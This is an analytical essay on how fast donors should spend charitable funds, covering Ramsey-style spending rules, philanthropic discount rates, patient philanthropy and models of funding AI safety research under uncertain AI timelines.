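With *r* = 5%, *d* = 1% and *n* = 1.5, the best spending rate is about 2.3% a year. With *n* = 1 it is 1%, because the rule then reduces to *s* = *d*. A donor with $100 million would start by giving away about $2.3 million a year at *n* = 1.5, or $1 million at *n* = 1. The slower plan leaves more money to grow, and after about 64 years it pays out more each year than the faster one.

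| Discount rate | Spending rate if *n* = 1 | If *n* = 1.5 | If *n* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| 1% | 1.0% | 2.3% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 10% | 10.0% | 8.3% | 7.5% |

The rule breaks down if returns diminish too slowly. At *n* = 0.8, with the same 5% return and 1% discount rate, it gives a spending rate of zero. Waiting always does more good, so a donor who followed the rule would never give.

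How much a foundation loses by spending at the wrong rate depends heavily on *d*. MacAskill notes that many foundations spend close to the legal minimum of 5% of their endowment a year. If *n* = 1, a foundation that does this forever achieves as much as it would by following the rule with an eleventh of its starting money if *d* = 1%, or with 86% of it if *d* = 3%. In *Effective Altruism Spending Strategies*, Irlam (2017) found that the best strategy beat spending at a constant rate by 19–29%, depending on the cause, and called the choice of strategy only moderately important.

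### Why patient donors should spend slowly

Most people would rather have something now than later, even if nothing could go wrong in between. Economists call this pure time preference, and Ramsey thought it "ethically indefensible". MacAskill gives the example of someone who hides a bomb in the woods, where it will kill a child. Hiding the bomb seems no less wrong if it goes off in a hundred years, killing a child not yet born, than if it goes off next week.

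Trammell argues that patient donors can buy influence over the future cheaply from impatient people. In his 2020 interview with Wiblin and colleagues at 80,000 Hours, he gives the example of land. A hundred-year lease costs about 90% as much as owning the land, so the right to use it from year 100 onwards costs only about 10%. A donor who discounts at 1% a year and expects the land to stay equally useful would value those later years at about 37% of the total.

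He adds that American shares returned over 7% a year in the past century, which would double an investment about every ten years. Reasons to give now instead of in a century therefore have to outweigh growth by a factor of about 1,000. He also argues that the present is probably not the best time to spend the money, just as the person in need whom you happen to pass in the street is probably not the one it could help most.

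The argument is stronger when less patient donors support the same cause. *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (Trammell, 2020) examines how one donor's schedule affects the others'. In the simplest cases in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell, 2021), the patient donors spend nothing at first. In the discussion under *Phil Trammell: The case for ignoring the world's current problems*, Trammell estimated that a patient donor might start spending after about 50 years if there is one other funder, with equal wealth and ordinary impatience. If the aim is to raise human consumption in general, he estimated that the wait might be about a thousand years, until the fund owns a large share of the world's wealth.

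Trammell admits that such a fund would probably never get that far, although waiting would still do the most good in expectation. At a failure rate of 0.5% a year, the fund's chance of lasting a thousand years is about 0.7%. A donor can reject a plan that depends on such unlikely successes and still accept the argument for waiting a few decades.

### What belongs in the discount rate

A donor without pure time preference still has reasons to discount. Dickens lists four. The money could become worthless, somebody could seize it, the people controlling it could stop sharing the donor's values, or the best opportunities could disappear. He made rough estimates for most of these:

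| Reason | Yearly rate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 0.0013–0.26% | Published estimates |
| AI makes money useless | 0.1–2.97% | Surveys and forecasts up to 2020 |
| A government seizes assets | 0.05% | Russia and China, among 23 countries since 1900 |
| A long-lasting institution fails or abandons its values | 0.5% | Trammell's quick look at old institutions |
| An individual donor's values change | About 10% | Surveys of effective altruists |

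For an institution, these rates add up to between 0.6% and 3.7% a year, assuming the 0.5% already includes the risk of seizure. Some of the AI risk is also extinction risk, so the upper end counts that part twice and is slightly too high given these rates. But AI accounts for most of the upper end, and many forecasters now expect transformative AI much sooner than they did in 2020.

For an individual, though, a 10% yearly chance of losing interest outweighs a 5% return, so a person who merely plans to give later should usually give now or hand the money to an institution. *Giving later* recommends paying into a donor-advised fund, an account reserved for charity, because donors may change their minds and because the gift can encourage others. Such an account stops donors from spending the money on themselves, as MacAskill notes, but they can still choose a worse charity later.

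The 0.5% for institutions may be too low, because an institution can last for centuries by changing what it stands for. One commenter on *Estimating the Philanthropic Discount Rate* gave the example of the Catholic Church, which promotes quite different things today than it did in the 11th century. People also disagree about what the record of failed charities shows. According to a forum exchange about his paper, Trammell suggested that many of the founders may not have intended their charities to be permanent. One participant added that even if a huge number of waqfs (Islamic charitable endowments) had failed, a new one might still have a real chance of lasting a thousand years.

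Even a fund that survives cannot outgrow the economy forever. MacAskill puts world growth at about 2.25% a year. At that rate, a fund that starts with a millionth of the world's wealth and earns 5% a year would own all of it in roughly 500 years, so its returns would have to fall well before then.

*Reverse engineering the philanthropic discount rate* tries to avoid some of this guesswork by inferring ordinary investors' discount rate from financial markets, then adjusting it for how philanthropists differ. The market data are better than the data on failed charities, but the size of the adjustment is still a guess.

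### Learning more, or acting before the best opportunities go

Dickens thought changes in opportunities mattered more than any other part of the discount rate, and that in some causes they could raise or lower it by about 10 percentage points. MacAskill makes a similar point by comparing the gains from investing with the gains from learning where to give. Investing a donation for thirty years at a 5% return multiplies it by 4.3. He cites estimates that saving a life costs about $3,500 through bed nets and about $7 million through extra US government spending, so a donor who learned of this difference by waiting would save 2,000 times as many lives per dollar.

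Irlam also advises donors to delay while knowledge is still growing. GiveWell, a nonprofit that looks for highly cost-effective charities, estimated that its best option cost $2,066 per life saved or equivalent in 2012 and $443 in 2019, after adjusting for inflation. The good done per dollar rose by about 25% a year, compared with a 5% investment return. But part of that increase came from revised estimates, and a donor doesn't always learn by waiting. MacAskill notes that somebody has to pay for new information, and that funding research or a new organisation can also produce it.

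Other donors may take the best opportunities while a patient donor waits. Eradicating smallpox cost about $1.6 billion in today's money and saved at least 60 million lives, or at most $27 per life. Efforts against polio and measles have been harder and more expensive. MacAskill guesses that opportunities overall are disappearing faster than new ones arise. He thinks the case for giving early is even stronger when donors with similar values will have much more money later. AI safety may be in this position, if the donors who hold shares in AI companies sell them and keep their promises.

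Even if giving opportunities generally get worse over time, waiting for an exceptional one can be better than giving now. MacAskill calls this strategy "watch then pounce". In his example, the best opportunity today has a value of 1. Each year there is a 10% chance that one with a value of 2 appears, and otherwise the best option becomes 20% worse. After seven years, there is a 52% chance that the better option has appeared, so the expected value of waiting is 1.04, slightly more than that of giving now.

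MacAskill assumes that a donor who never finds the better option achieves nothing. If she instead falls back on whatever is left, a limit of five years is enough to make waiting worthwhile. If she can wait indefinitely, waiting is worthwhile as long as her yearly chance of losing the money is below about 9%, even with no investment return. An institution with a 0.5% yearly failure rate should therefore wait, while an individual with a 10% yearly chance of losing interest in giving should give now. This result depends on a 10% chance each year of doubling her impact, which is generous.

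Another argument for giving now is that good done today may grow. MacAskill cites studies that found yearly returns of 30–39% on cash given to poor people and 7–48% on iron roofs, far above stock market returns. But he argues that these returns do not keep compounding, because recipients don't put all their gains into whatever does the most good next. The benefits spread out until they grow only as fast as the world economy. The high early returns therefore make a donation more valuable whether it is made now or later.

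He makes an exception for building a movement. By its lowest estimate, his organisation, Giving What We Can, raised $6 for top charities for every dollar it received, and some of the donors it recruited also funded more of its fundraising. If those donors share the original donor's values, they are effectively reinvesting the gains, so recruitment can compete with the stock market until its best opportunities are fully funded.

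*Two arguments against patient philanthropy* (Bouchard 2025) points out that people who receive cash could put it in an index fund and earn the same 7% as a foundation. If they would rather spend it, a foundation that invests on their behalf overrides their preferences. A patient donor can reply that she is trying to help people who are not yet alive. The objection also has less force for AI risk, because donors fund research and policy work rather than give cash to people who could invest it.

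### Dickens's models for existential risk

Ramsey's model suits spending whose benefits come in the same year, such as cash transfers. Work that lowers extinction risk can keep helping for as long as the risk stays lower. In *Giving now vs later for existential risk*, Dickens (2020) therefore considers spending that permanently changes the yearly risk, and compares spending a fund now with spending it in a hundred years.

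He measures money in units of whatever it costs to halve the risk. If *p* is the yearly risk of extinction and a donor spends *x* units, the risk falls to *p*/(1 + *x*). One unit halves it, and another two units halve it again. These look like steeply diminishing returns, but humanity's expected survival time is roughly one divided by the yearly risk, or (1 + *x*)/*p* years. Every extra dollar therefore adds the same number of years. Money invested for a year buys (1 + *r*) times as much, but it is useful only if humanity survives that year, so waiting is better when

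(1 + *r*) × (1 − *p*) > 1

This means roughly that the return must exceed the risk of extinction. The published estimates of this risk that Dickens used averaged 0.23% a year, and the highest was 0.71%, so nearly any ordinary investment would earn enough to justify waiting.

The answer changes if other people will spend much more in the future. Their money makes later donations less important, and giving now raises the chance that humanity is still around when they spend it. Dickens calculated the return needed to justify waiting for a donor with $1 billion and a starting risk of 0.2% a year:

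| Others' spending in a century | Return needed if $10 million halves the risk | Return needed if $100 billion halves the risk |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0.20% | 0.20% |
| $10 billion | 1.2% | 0.22% |
| $1 trillion | 5.5% | 1.2% |
| $10 trillion | 8.0% | 3.1% |

A donor who expects a 5% return and $1 trillion of outside spending should give now if reducing risk is cheap and wait if it is expensive. The donor should also subtract wage growth from the return, since most of the money pays for people's work. If researchers' pay grows by 2.25% a year, a 5% return is worth about 2.75%.

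If a reduction in risk lasts only a century, giving now becomes more attractive. It is always better once the fund has more than 2.7 times the cost of halving the risk, because no amount of money can remove more than one century's risk. If a donation attracts other donors for only a hundred years, its timing hardly matters, because a later donation would set off the same growth in the movement. If the growth never stops, a rate above about 1% a year usually favours giving now, though Dickens did not fully trust the program he used to calculate this.

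Dickens guessed that movement growth mattered more than other donors' impatience. He concluded, with weak confidence, that people funding work on existential risk should spread their spending out but probably spend at a relatively high rate. This differs greatly from the conclusion of his simplest model. His hundred-year gap is far too coarse for choosing between a grant in 2026 and one in 2030.

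### Whether this is an unusually influential time

In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), MacAskill argued that the present decades probably do not matter far more than later ones. If they did, waiting for a century would be a mistake. If civilisation lasts for a million centuries and each is equally likely to be the most influential, the chance that it is ours is one in a million. New dangers such as AI are evidence that our century is special, but he thought the evidence would have to be extraordinarily strong to overcome such long odds. He also expected later people to know more about how to do good, which would give them more influence.

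Ord replied that MacAskill had started from the wrong probability. Some of the events that would make a century pivotal, such as extinction, can happen only once, and if one happens early, no later century can be the pivotal one. Early centuries should therefore have a higher starting probability than late ones. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating the chance of something that has not happened yet, gives a chance of 1/(*N* + 2) for the next century after *N* centuries without the event. Counting from the start of farming, about 100 centuries ago, the chance is about 1%. Counting from the start of our species, about 2,000 centuries ago, it is 0.05%, still 500 times as high as one in a million.

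Others objected that people alive today are not a random sample of everyone who will ever live, because they know they live early, while all of humanity is still on one planet and a single disaster could affect everyone.

Dickens calculated that with a constant extinction risk of 0.2% a year, humanity's chance of lasting another 10,000 years would be about 1 in 500 million. Anyone who expects a long future must therefore believe either that the risk is already far lower or that it is high now and will fall.

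If the risk is already low, as MacAskill's argument suggests, donors should use a low discount rate and spend slowly. If it is high now and will fall, as Ord's reply allows, they should spend faster at first and slow down later. How much faster is unclear. In one model Dickens tried, a discount rate that started high and then declined raised today's best spending rate only from 0.10% to 0.11%. In one of Trammell's models, with some plausible parameters, the best spending rate equals the current discount rate.

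Donors can choose between giving now and giving later without settling which century is the most influential. At a 5% return, money multiplies by about 11 in fifty years. Giving now is therefore better than waiting fifty years if a dollar now does more than about 11 times as much good as a dollar then, or somewhat less than that once the chance of losing the money is included. The present could easily meet this threshold without being the most important time in history.

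A dangerous time does not always call for immediate spending either. *Should We Prioritize Long-Term Existential Risk?*, another essay by Dickens, argues that reducing existential risk is more valuable when the risk is already low. If the risk of extinction is 50% a century, humanity lasts two centuries on average, and permanently halving the risk adds two more. If the risk is 2%, halving it adds fifty. But if the reduction lasts only one century, halving a 50% risk raises the chance of surviving that century from 50% to 75%, while halving a 2% risk raises it only from 98% to 99%. The case for spending during the dangerous period is therefore much stronger for work whose effects fade.

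Some of the disagreement comes from the word "patient". *Should Patient Philanthropists Invest Differently?* notes that some people use it for donors with no pure time preference and others for people who doubt that we live at a particularly important time. Someone can care equally about every generation and still want to spend everything within five years because she expects AI to arrive by then.

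### What became of the patient fund

Founders Pledge helps entrepreneurs give to charity. Its 2020 report *Investing to Give* examined the choice between giving money and investing it. The next year, Founders Pledge launched a fund that would wait for exceptional opportunities, for centuries if necessary. According to *Announcing the Patient Philanthropy Fund*, the fund started with $1 million. Founders Pledge planned to widen the fund's investments once it held $10 million, and to make it independent once it held $100 million, or after ten years if it held at least $10 million by then.

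The Patient Philanthropy Fund has grown slowly. Its page on the Founders Pledge site lists its size as $3,249,320. At a 5% return, that would reach only about $4.1 million in five years, so meeting the $10 million target by 2031 would require large new donations. The page lists three grants: $2,000 in 2023, $2,600 in 2024 and $5,393 in 2025. The 2025 grant was about 0.17% of the fund, well below the spending rates in the table above.

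The fund makes these grants mainly for practice, so that it has a working grantmaking process when it is time to spend on a large scale. They total less than $10,000, which is very little practice for one day spending tens of millions. *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* expresses doubt that scaling up quickly from small to huge amounts of giving works well.

Giving What We Can no longer recommends the fund, though people can still donate to it through Giving What We Can's website. It made the change because it now recommends only programmes chosen by evaluators it has examined and decided to rely on, not because it had rejected the case for patience.

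Trammell is on the fund's management committee. In 2020 he doubted that COVID-19 was a reason for patient donors to spend, because most of the damage would come within a few years, and governments and impatient donors would pay to limit it. He thought patient donors should wait for crises with unusually long-lasting effects, or until they were rich enough to make a bigger difference. Transformative AI could be such a crisis. The 2025 grant went to METR, which measures how quickly AI capabilities are advancing, but Founders Pledge called that year a quiet one for the fund and kept nearly all the money invested. MacAskill still favours saving, but in his recent discussion with Davidson the time to spend is during the intelligence explosion rather than in a distant century.

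## Spending when AI may arrive at any time

A patient donor who discounts the future at 1% a year and earns 5% on her capital should spend about 2.3% of it annually, if *n* = 1.5. She should spend faster if transformative AI could arrive in any year and would make her money worthless.

### The hazard rate as a discount rate

Money set aside for year *t* does good only if AI has not arrived by then, so the donor multiplies its value by the survival curve, *S*(*t*). With a constant hazard rate *h*, the survival curve is e^(−*ht*). She already multiplies by e^(−*dt*) for her other reasons to discount, and the two together make e^(−(*d* + *h*)*t*). A constant hazard rate therefore simply adds to the discount rate:

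*s* = *r* − (*r* − *d* − *h*)/*n*

With *r* = 5%, *n* = 1.5 and *d* = 1%, a hazard rate of 10% raises the spending rate from 2.3% to 9% a year. Her capital and yearly gifts then shrink by 4% a year instead of growing by 2.7%.

The economist Menahem Yaari worked out this result in the 1960s for people who don't know when they will die. *Optimal Retirement Consumption with a Stochastic Force of Mortality* (Huang, Milevsky and Salisbury, 2012) reviews his model. In it, a retiree with no heirs has no use for money after her death, so she adds her yearly risk of dying to her discount rate.

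To use a forecast in this rule, a donor has to convert it into a yearly rate. If the chance of AI within *T* years is *P*, the constant yearly hazard rate is 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*T*). This conversion is easy to get wrong. *Estimating the Philanthropic Discount Rate* converts a 50% chance of AGI between 2013 and 2050 into 1.11% a year, but the formula gives about 1.9%.

| Forecast | Hazard rate | Spending rate |
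|---|---|---|
| 50% within 30 years | 2.3% | 3.9% |
| 20% within 5 years | 4.4% | 5.2% |
| 50% within 7 years | 9.4% | 8.6% |
| 50% within 3 years | 20.6% | 16% |

### A hazard rate that rises and falls

Few people think the hazard rate is constant. It may rise as AI research gets closer to its goal, and fall if that goal proves harder than expected. Dickens argued that if nobody has built superintelligent AI after a thousand years, some fundamental barrier must be preventing it.

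On the best plan, spending in year *t* is proportional to

[e^((*r* − *d*)*t*) × *S*(*t*)]^(1/*n*)

The exponent 1/*n* makes spending fall more slowly than the survival curve when returns diminish steeply. Huang and colleagues give the example of a 65-year-old with $100, a 2.5% return, an equal discount rate and *n* = 4. She spends $4.61 in the first year and plans to spend $3.59 at 90, an age she has a 37% chance of reaching. She has only a 5% chance of reaching 100, but she still plans to spend $2.18 that year, about half of what she spends in the first.

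The share of capital to spend depends on the current hazard rate and all future ones. When *n* = 1, the share is one divided by the expected number of years before AI arrives, with later years discounted at *d*. Suppose the hazard rate is 5% for three years, 20% for the next five and 3% after that, and *d* is 1%.

| Time from now | Hazard rate | Best spending rate | Spending rate if this hazard lasted forever |
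|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5% | 7.9% | 6% |
| 3 years | 20% | 8.4% | 21% |
| 6 years | 20% | 5.5% | 21% |
| 8 years | 3% | 4.0% | 4% |

A donor who puts only the current hazard rate into the formula would spend far too fast in the high-hazard years. Even at the start of that period, there is more than a one in three chance that AI will not arrive during it, and then the money may have to last for decades. The best spending rate therefore starts falling while the hazard is still at its peak.

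### If money keeps its value

The discount rate should include the hazard rate only to the extent that AI would make money useless, and MacAskill and Davidson do not expect it to. In his upper estimate of this risk, Dickens assumed that AI would always make money useless, although he thought it likely that AI could put existing resources to good use.

Let *q* be the chance that money keeps its value after AI arrives, and suppose that the donor then faces the same giving opportunities and investment return as before, without the hazard. She would go back to spending *s*₁ = 2.3% a year. Before AI arrives, her best spending rate solves

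*ns* + *hq*(*s*/*s*₁)^*n* = *d* + *h* + (*n* − 1)*r*

| Chance that money keeps its value | Best spending rate before AI arrives |
|---|---|
| 0% | 9.0% |
| 10% | 6.1% |
| 50% | 3.3% |
| 100% | 2.3% |

Even a 10% chance removes about two-fifths of the increase. If the donor spent 9% a year before AI arrived and 2.3% afterwards, a dollar left over would do about 7.6 times as much good as a dollar spent just before it arrived. A small chance of such a large gain is a good reason to save some money. The figures would change if AI made giving opportunities better or worse.

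Money might even be worth more when AI arrives. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models households that expect AI to replace human labour. Each household will control a share of the AI labour in proportion to its wealth on the day AI arrives. Households start by saving about 80% of the economy's output. Without this competition for AI labour, they would run down their capital for the first 5 to 12 years, because they expect to be richer later.

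Maresca calls the 80% figure extreme and suggests that borrowing limits, differing beliefs or gradual automation would lower it. The competition is also zero-sum, and since all the households save equally, none ends up with a larger share. Donors with the same goals would gain nothing by outbidding each other, but might gain by outbidding people with other goals.

### Dickens's model of a research threshold

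Ramsey's model treats the good done each year as separate. But safety research accumulates, and its value may depend on whether people have done enough of it by the time AI arrives. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?*, Dickens (2021) built a model around this idea.

All AI safety donors act together in the model. Once a decade, for two centuries, they choose how much of their capital to spend on research and invest the rest. AGI arrives at an unknown date. If total research has reached a threshold by then, humanity survives and the donors get value equal to the logarithm of their remaining capital. Otherwise everyone dies and the value is zero. Nobody knows the threshold either. The donors maximise the sum, over all decades, of

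(chance AGI arrives in that decade) × (chance research has reached the threshold) × ln(capital left)

Both unknowns follow log-normal distributions, in which half the median is as likely as double the median and very high values are possible. Dickens found the best schedule by computer for three median dates:

| Median date of AGI | Best spending |
|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% a year in the first decade, then 1–2% |
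| 2050, about 30 years away | A peak of about 3% a year |
| 100 years | Nothing for 50 years, then about 1% a year |

Shorter timelines call for faster spending, which was the intuition he wanted to test, but the rates are low. For a median timeline of a hundred years, the constant-hazard formula with *n* = 1.5 gives 2.8% a year from the start, while spending in this model is zero for the first half century. Only the total amount of research matters in the model, so research done in year 50 can fully replace research done today if AGI has not arrived by then. Invested money will also buy far more research by that time.

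That conclusion relies on money turning into research instantly and at any scale. If the research includes long sequences of tasks that must be done in order, a donor who waits 50 years can't buy them all at once. The model's ten-year periods are also too coarse for short timelines. If someone's median estimate for AI's arrival is seven years away, most of the probability falls within the first period, and she can't use the model to decide whether to spend in 2027 or 2033.

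William Kiely objected in the comments to valuing leftover capital. He argued that if friendly AGI can handle all later dangers, humanity gets an enormously valuable future whether or not donors have money left, so they should simply maximise the chance of friendly AGI. In Dickens's model, by contrast, a slightly higher risk of extinction is worth accepting if it leaves donors with enough extra money afterwards.

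An earlier draft of the model had worked the way Kiely wanted. In that draft, donors also spent faster when timelines were shorter, but they spent a much larger share of the budget each decade. With short timelines and low investment returns, they spent everything that was left in or just before the decade of greatest risk. Dickens had worried that this version made the answer trivial, because donors had nothing else to spend money on. Kiely suggested setting aside a separate budget for other causes. Dickens replied that he had no firm view of the world after AGI and had mainly wanted to know whether timelines mattered at all.

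Kiely's objection is strong for anyone whose main aim is to prevent extinction, and it means that 5% a year should not be taken as a ceiling. The logarithm causes another problem. Because extinction has a fixed value of zero, the model's answer depends on the unit used to count money, which should make no difference. Suppose donors with $10 billion consider spending a tenth of it. With money counted in billions, the spending must raise the chance of survival by about 5% of its current level to be worthwhile. With money counted in single dollars, an increase of about 0.5% is enough.

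Another commenter asked about labour instead of money. Dickens tried a version in which the field starts with 1% of the labour it will probably need, capacity building makes it grow by 20% a year, and the median date is 2050. The best schedule in this version put all labour into capacity building until 2050, and about 30% of each decade's labour into research after that. The first three decades were the same when he let researchers keep working from year to year, with 3% leaving annually, though he wasn't sure he had modelled this correctly.

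This is an extreme version of Ord's advice, and it leaves humanity with no new safety research if AGI comes before 2050, which has a 50% chance. The starting point explains much of this. At 20% a year, a field needs 25 years to grow a hundredfold, so research would probably fall short anyway if AGI came early. The model also assumes that growth can continue without limit. A field that was running out of recruits or mentors would have to start research much earlier.

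### Equal gifts up to an unknown date

Dickens returned to the problem because he had put much of his money from working at a technology startup into a donor-advised fund, which might make up most of what he ever gives. In *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, Dickens (2026) assumes that this money will stop mattering at the "singularity" and asks how much to give each year until then.

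If he knew when AI would arrive, he would give the same amount every year. The effects of early gifts can compound, while later gifts benefit from better information, so spreading them evenly is a reasonable compromise for someone who can't tell which matters more. He would give 20% of the original fund each year if he had five years left, and 10% if he had ten.

If the two dates are equally likely, he splits the fund in half. He gives away one half over five years, which is 10% of the whole fund a year, and the other half over ten years, which is 5% a year. He therefore gives away 15% a year for the first five years and 5% a year for the next five. If AI arrives after five years, a quarter of the fund is unspent.

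The same reasoning works for any distribution of arrival dates. If *p*(*t*) is the chance that AI arrives in year *t*, the gift in year *T* is the sum of *p*(*t*)/*t* over all dates from *T* onwards. If AI has a 40% chance of arriving in year 2, a 30% chance in year 4 and a 30% chance in year 10, the donor gives 30.5% a year for the first two years, 10.5% a year for the next two and 3% a year for the last six.

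Dickens tried two distributions with a median AI arrival time of seven years: a log-normal and a Pareto, which gives very late dates more probability. He set the earliest possible date in the Pareto case at three years. In both cases, the recommended giving was around 20% in the first year and less later, and it fell faster in the Pareto case.

That is more than the 14% a year he would give if he were certain of having seven years. The rule averages 1/*t* over the possible dates, and early dates count most in this average. With logarithmic returns and no discounting, the best first gift is one divided by the average *t*, which gives 13.3% instead of 15% in the five-or-ten-year case. The gap is larger for wider distributions. For a log-normal distribution with a median of seven years and a 68% chance that AI arrives in about 3 to 16 years, equal giving starts at about 19% and the logarithmic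 rule at about 10%.

So equal giving is a cautious compromise rather than the best plan under Ramsey's model, though someone who thinks early gifts compound strongly could still prefer it. Equal giving also spends money much faster than the 2021 model does, mainly because money is now assumed to have no value after AI arrives.

The rule leaves out investment returns and a gradual arrival of AI, and it doesn't directly compare the value of early and late gifts. Ordinary returns matter little over such short periods. At 5% a year, the first gift in the example rises from 15% to about 17%. Much higher returns on AI investments would matter more, but Dickens doubted that donors could count on them. One commenter said he expects others to donate more in future and accounts for this in his own giving. If they do, early gifts may be worth more.

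### After a year without AI

Dickens recommends recalculating before each gift, because a year without AI changes the distribution of arrival dates even if the donor has learned nothing else. With a constant hazard rate, the expected wait stays the same and the donor keeps spending the same share of what is left. Under a log-normal distribution, the expected wait eventually gets longer, so she should spend more slowly. If the hazard rate will soon rise, she may need to spend faster.

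Equal giving has the flaw that recalculating can change a donor's spending even when the forecast stays the same. If AI is expected in either five or ten years, the forecast doesn't change during the first four. Yet a donor who recalculates each year gives 15% of the original fund in the first year and 21% in the fifth, then only 3% a year. Each recalculation moves money from the ten-year half of the fund to the five-year half, which has been shrinking faster. Under the logarithmic rule, the donor gives 13.3% a year for five years and then 6.7%, with or without recalculating.

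Donors also learn from technical progress, not just from the passage of time. Households in Maresca's model only shift probability from years that have passed to years still to come, though he suggests that a later version could let them update on technical breakthroughs. A year in which AI improved unexpectedly fast should raise a donor's hazard rate even though AI did not arrive.

A donor who expects to know more about AI's arrival date next year has little reason to give less this year, unless she also expects to learn where her money would do the most good. This reasoning carries over from Huang and colleagues' study of a retiree who will get news about her health, and whose discount rate equals her investment return. With *n* = 1, the prospect of news doesn't change what she should spend today. She should spend more if *n* is above 1, because she can cut back later if she turns out to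 have longer to live, and less if *n* is below 1. The effect was fairly small in their numerical examples.

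## A full model of spending on research and influence

Dickens's 2021 model counts all the safety research that donors have funded by the time AI arrives, and assumes that none of it goes out of date. But some of what donors pay for can lose its value. For example, good relations with one AI company are worth little if a rival builds AGI first. In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (2022), Cook and Corlouer model research and influence separately and let both lose value over time. They concluded that funders should together spend at least 5% of their capital on AI risk each year, and in some cases up to 35%. They estimated that funders were then spending 1–3%.

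### Money, research and influence

In the model, one funder controls all the money set aside for AI risk and wants to maximise the chance that AGI goes well. The funder spends *x* a year on research and *y* a year on influence, and invests the rest. Research covers everything that would help make AGI safe if the safety community fully controlled it, including technical knowledge and trained researchers. Influence is the community's control over how companies develop AGI, whether through personal connections or laws.

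Three equations describe how capital (*M*), research (*R*) and influence (*I*) change:

d*M*/d*t* = *r*(*t*) × *M* − *x* − *y*

d*R*/d*t* = *x*^*η* × *R*^*α* + *λR*

d*I*/d*t* = *c*(*t*) × *y*^*η* × *I*^*α* + *λI*

Capital starts at $4 billion. It grows at a rate *r* that begins at 20% a year, because the movement's wealth had been growing quickly, and falls towards 8.5%, a typical stock market return. Research and influence each have their own values of *η*, *α* and *λ*. The table gives Cook's guesses, with his 90% confidence intervals in brackets.

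| Parameter | What it sets | Research | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| *η* | How much more a larger yearly budget achieves | 0.3 (0.1 to 0.6) | 0.2 (0.1 to 0.5) |
| *α* | How the existing stock changes what money buys | 0 (−1.5 to 1) | 0.3 (−0.75 to 1) |
| *λ* | Yearly growth (if positive) or decay (if negative) | −0.03 (−0.2 to −0.01) | −0.25 (−3 to −0.15) |

A lower *η* means that returns diminish faster, the reverse of its meaning in Sempere and Trammell's model. With *η* = 0.3 and *α* = 0, spending $200 million in a year adds 4.9 units of research, and spending $400 million adds only 6.0. Spreading the $400 million evenly over two years adds 9.8, so the funder has a strong reason to avoid sudden bursts of spending.

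If *α* is positive, research gets cheaper as it accumulates, for instance because early work divides a problem into parts that many people can tackle. If *α* is negative, research gets more expensive, because progress depends on a few hard problems or because newcomers have more to learn. With *α* = −0.5, a field with four times as much research gets half as much new research from the same spending. Cook could not tell which effect was stronger for research and chose zero. For influence he chose a positive value, since a good reputation makes it easier to gain more trust.

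The decay rates make influence far more perishable than research. By 2030, research bought in 2022 has lost 21% of its value and influence has lost 86%. (In print, the influence equation subtracts *λI*. With a negative *λ* that would make influence grow, so the sign should be a plus.)

Research may decay faster than Cook assumed. He guessed that if AGI did not come until 2050, between 1% and 30% of research on the language models of 2022 would still be useful. The write-up calculates *λ* over 38 years, but 2022 to 2050 is 28 years, which implies a *λ* between −0.16 and −0.04. His choice of −0.03 is therefore optimistic, unless research on other subjects lasts longer.

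The last factor, *c*(*t*), lowers the influence that money buys as more groups compete to influence AI developers and more companies become able to build AGI. Cook set it at 1 in 2015 and 0.6 in 2022, with an eventual minimum of 0.02. Cook and Corlouer describe this minimum as making influence 50 times as expensive as in 2015. The equation implies a much larger increase, because *c* multiplies the result of spending and *η* is only 0.2. A funder would need 32 times as much money just to make up for a halving of *c*.

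### Preparedness and the chance of success

The model combines research and influence into a single measure, preparedness:

preparedness = [*γR*^*ρ* + (1 − *γ*)*I*^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*)

The weight *γ* sets the relative importance of research, and *ρ* sets how well research and influence can replace each other. Cook used *γ* = 0.6 and *ρ* = 0.3 because he thought that the problem was mainly technical but that nobody could solve it without influencing AI developers.

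Suppose the community has 100 units of research and 25 of influence. If the two are perfect substitutes (*ρ* = 1), preparedness is 70. With Cook's value of *ρ*, it is 61. If they are very poor substitutes (*ρ* = −10), it is 27, and more research hardly raises it.

The chance of success if AGI arrives at a given moment is an S-shaped function of preparedness:

*Q* = 1 / [1 + e^(−*l* × (preparedness − *m*))]

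Here *m* is the preparedness that gives a 50% chance of success, and *l* sets how steep the curve is. The version on the website of the Center on Long-Term Risk, where Cook worked, omits the "1 /". That must be a misprint, because *Q* is a probability and would then always be greater than 1.

Cook and Corlouer describe easy, medium and hard versions of the problem using the chance of success if AGI had arrived in 2022 and the steepness of the curve. The last two columns follow from the formula.

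| Difficulty | Chance of success in 2022 | *l* | Extra preparedness needed for a 50% chance | Value of an extra unit at that point, relative to 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 0.20 | 5.5 units | 1.3 times |
| Medium | 10% | 0.10 | 22 units | 2.8 times |
| Hard | 4% | 0.05 | 64 units | 6.5 times |

On the lower half of an S-curve, each unit of work is worth more than the one before, whereas under the logarithmic returns in Cotton-Barratt's models, each unit is worth less. A funder may therefore gain more by concentrating on the arrival dates for which the community can reach the steep part of the curve.

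Nobody knows when AGI will arrive, so the funder maximises

*U* = ∫ *Q*(*t*) × *p*(*t*) × e^(−*dt*) d*t*

where *p*(*t*) is the probability density of arrival at time *t*. The discount rate *d* is 2% a year and covers other catastrophes that would make the work useless. The integral adds up the chance of success over all possible arrival dates, weighted by how likely each date is. For example, suppose AGI will come in 2, 4 or 10 years, with probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%, and that the chance of success at those dates is 12%, 15% and 30%. The discounted total is about 16%, and nearly half of it comes from the ten-year case. Money still unspent when AGI arrives adds nothing.

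### Finding the best schedule

A funder can choose a different budget for every moment of the century, so nobody can try every schedule. Cook and Corlouer use optimal control, a branch of mathematics, to find conditions that the best schedule must meet.

As in Ramsey's model, a plan is optimal only if moving a dollar cannot improve it. At every moment, the last dollar spent on research must do as much good as the last dollar spent on influence, and as much as a dollar saved. An extra dollar of savings is worth less the later the funder receives it, because it has less time to grow. No money should be left over at the end of the planning period.

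For research with *α* = 0, these conditions give a simple rule. If *f* is the rate at which the value of an extra unit of research falls as possible arrival dates pass, spending on research should grow at

(*r* − *f*) / (1 − *η*)

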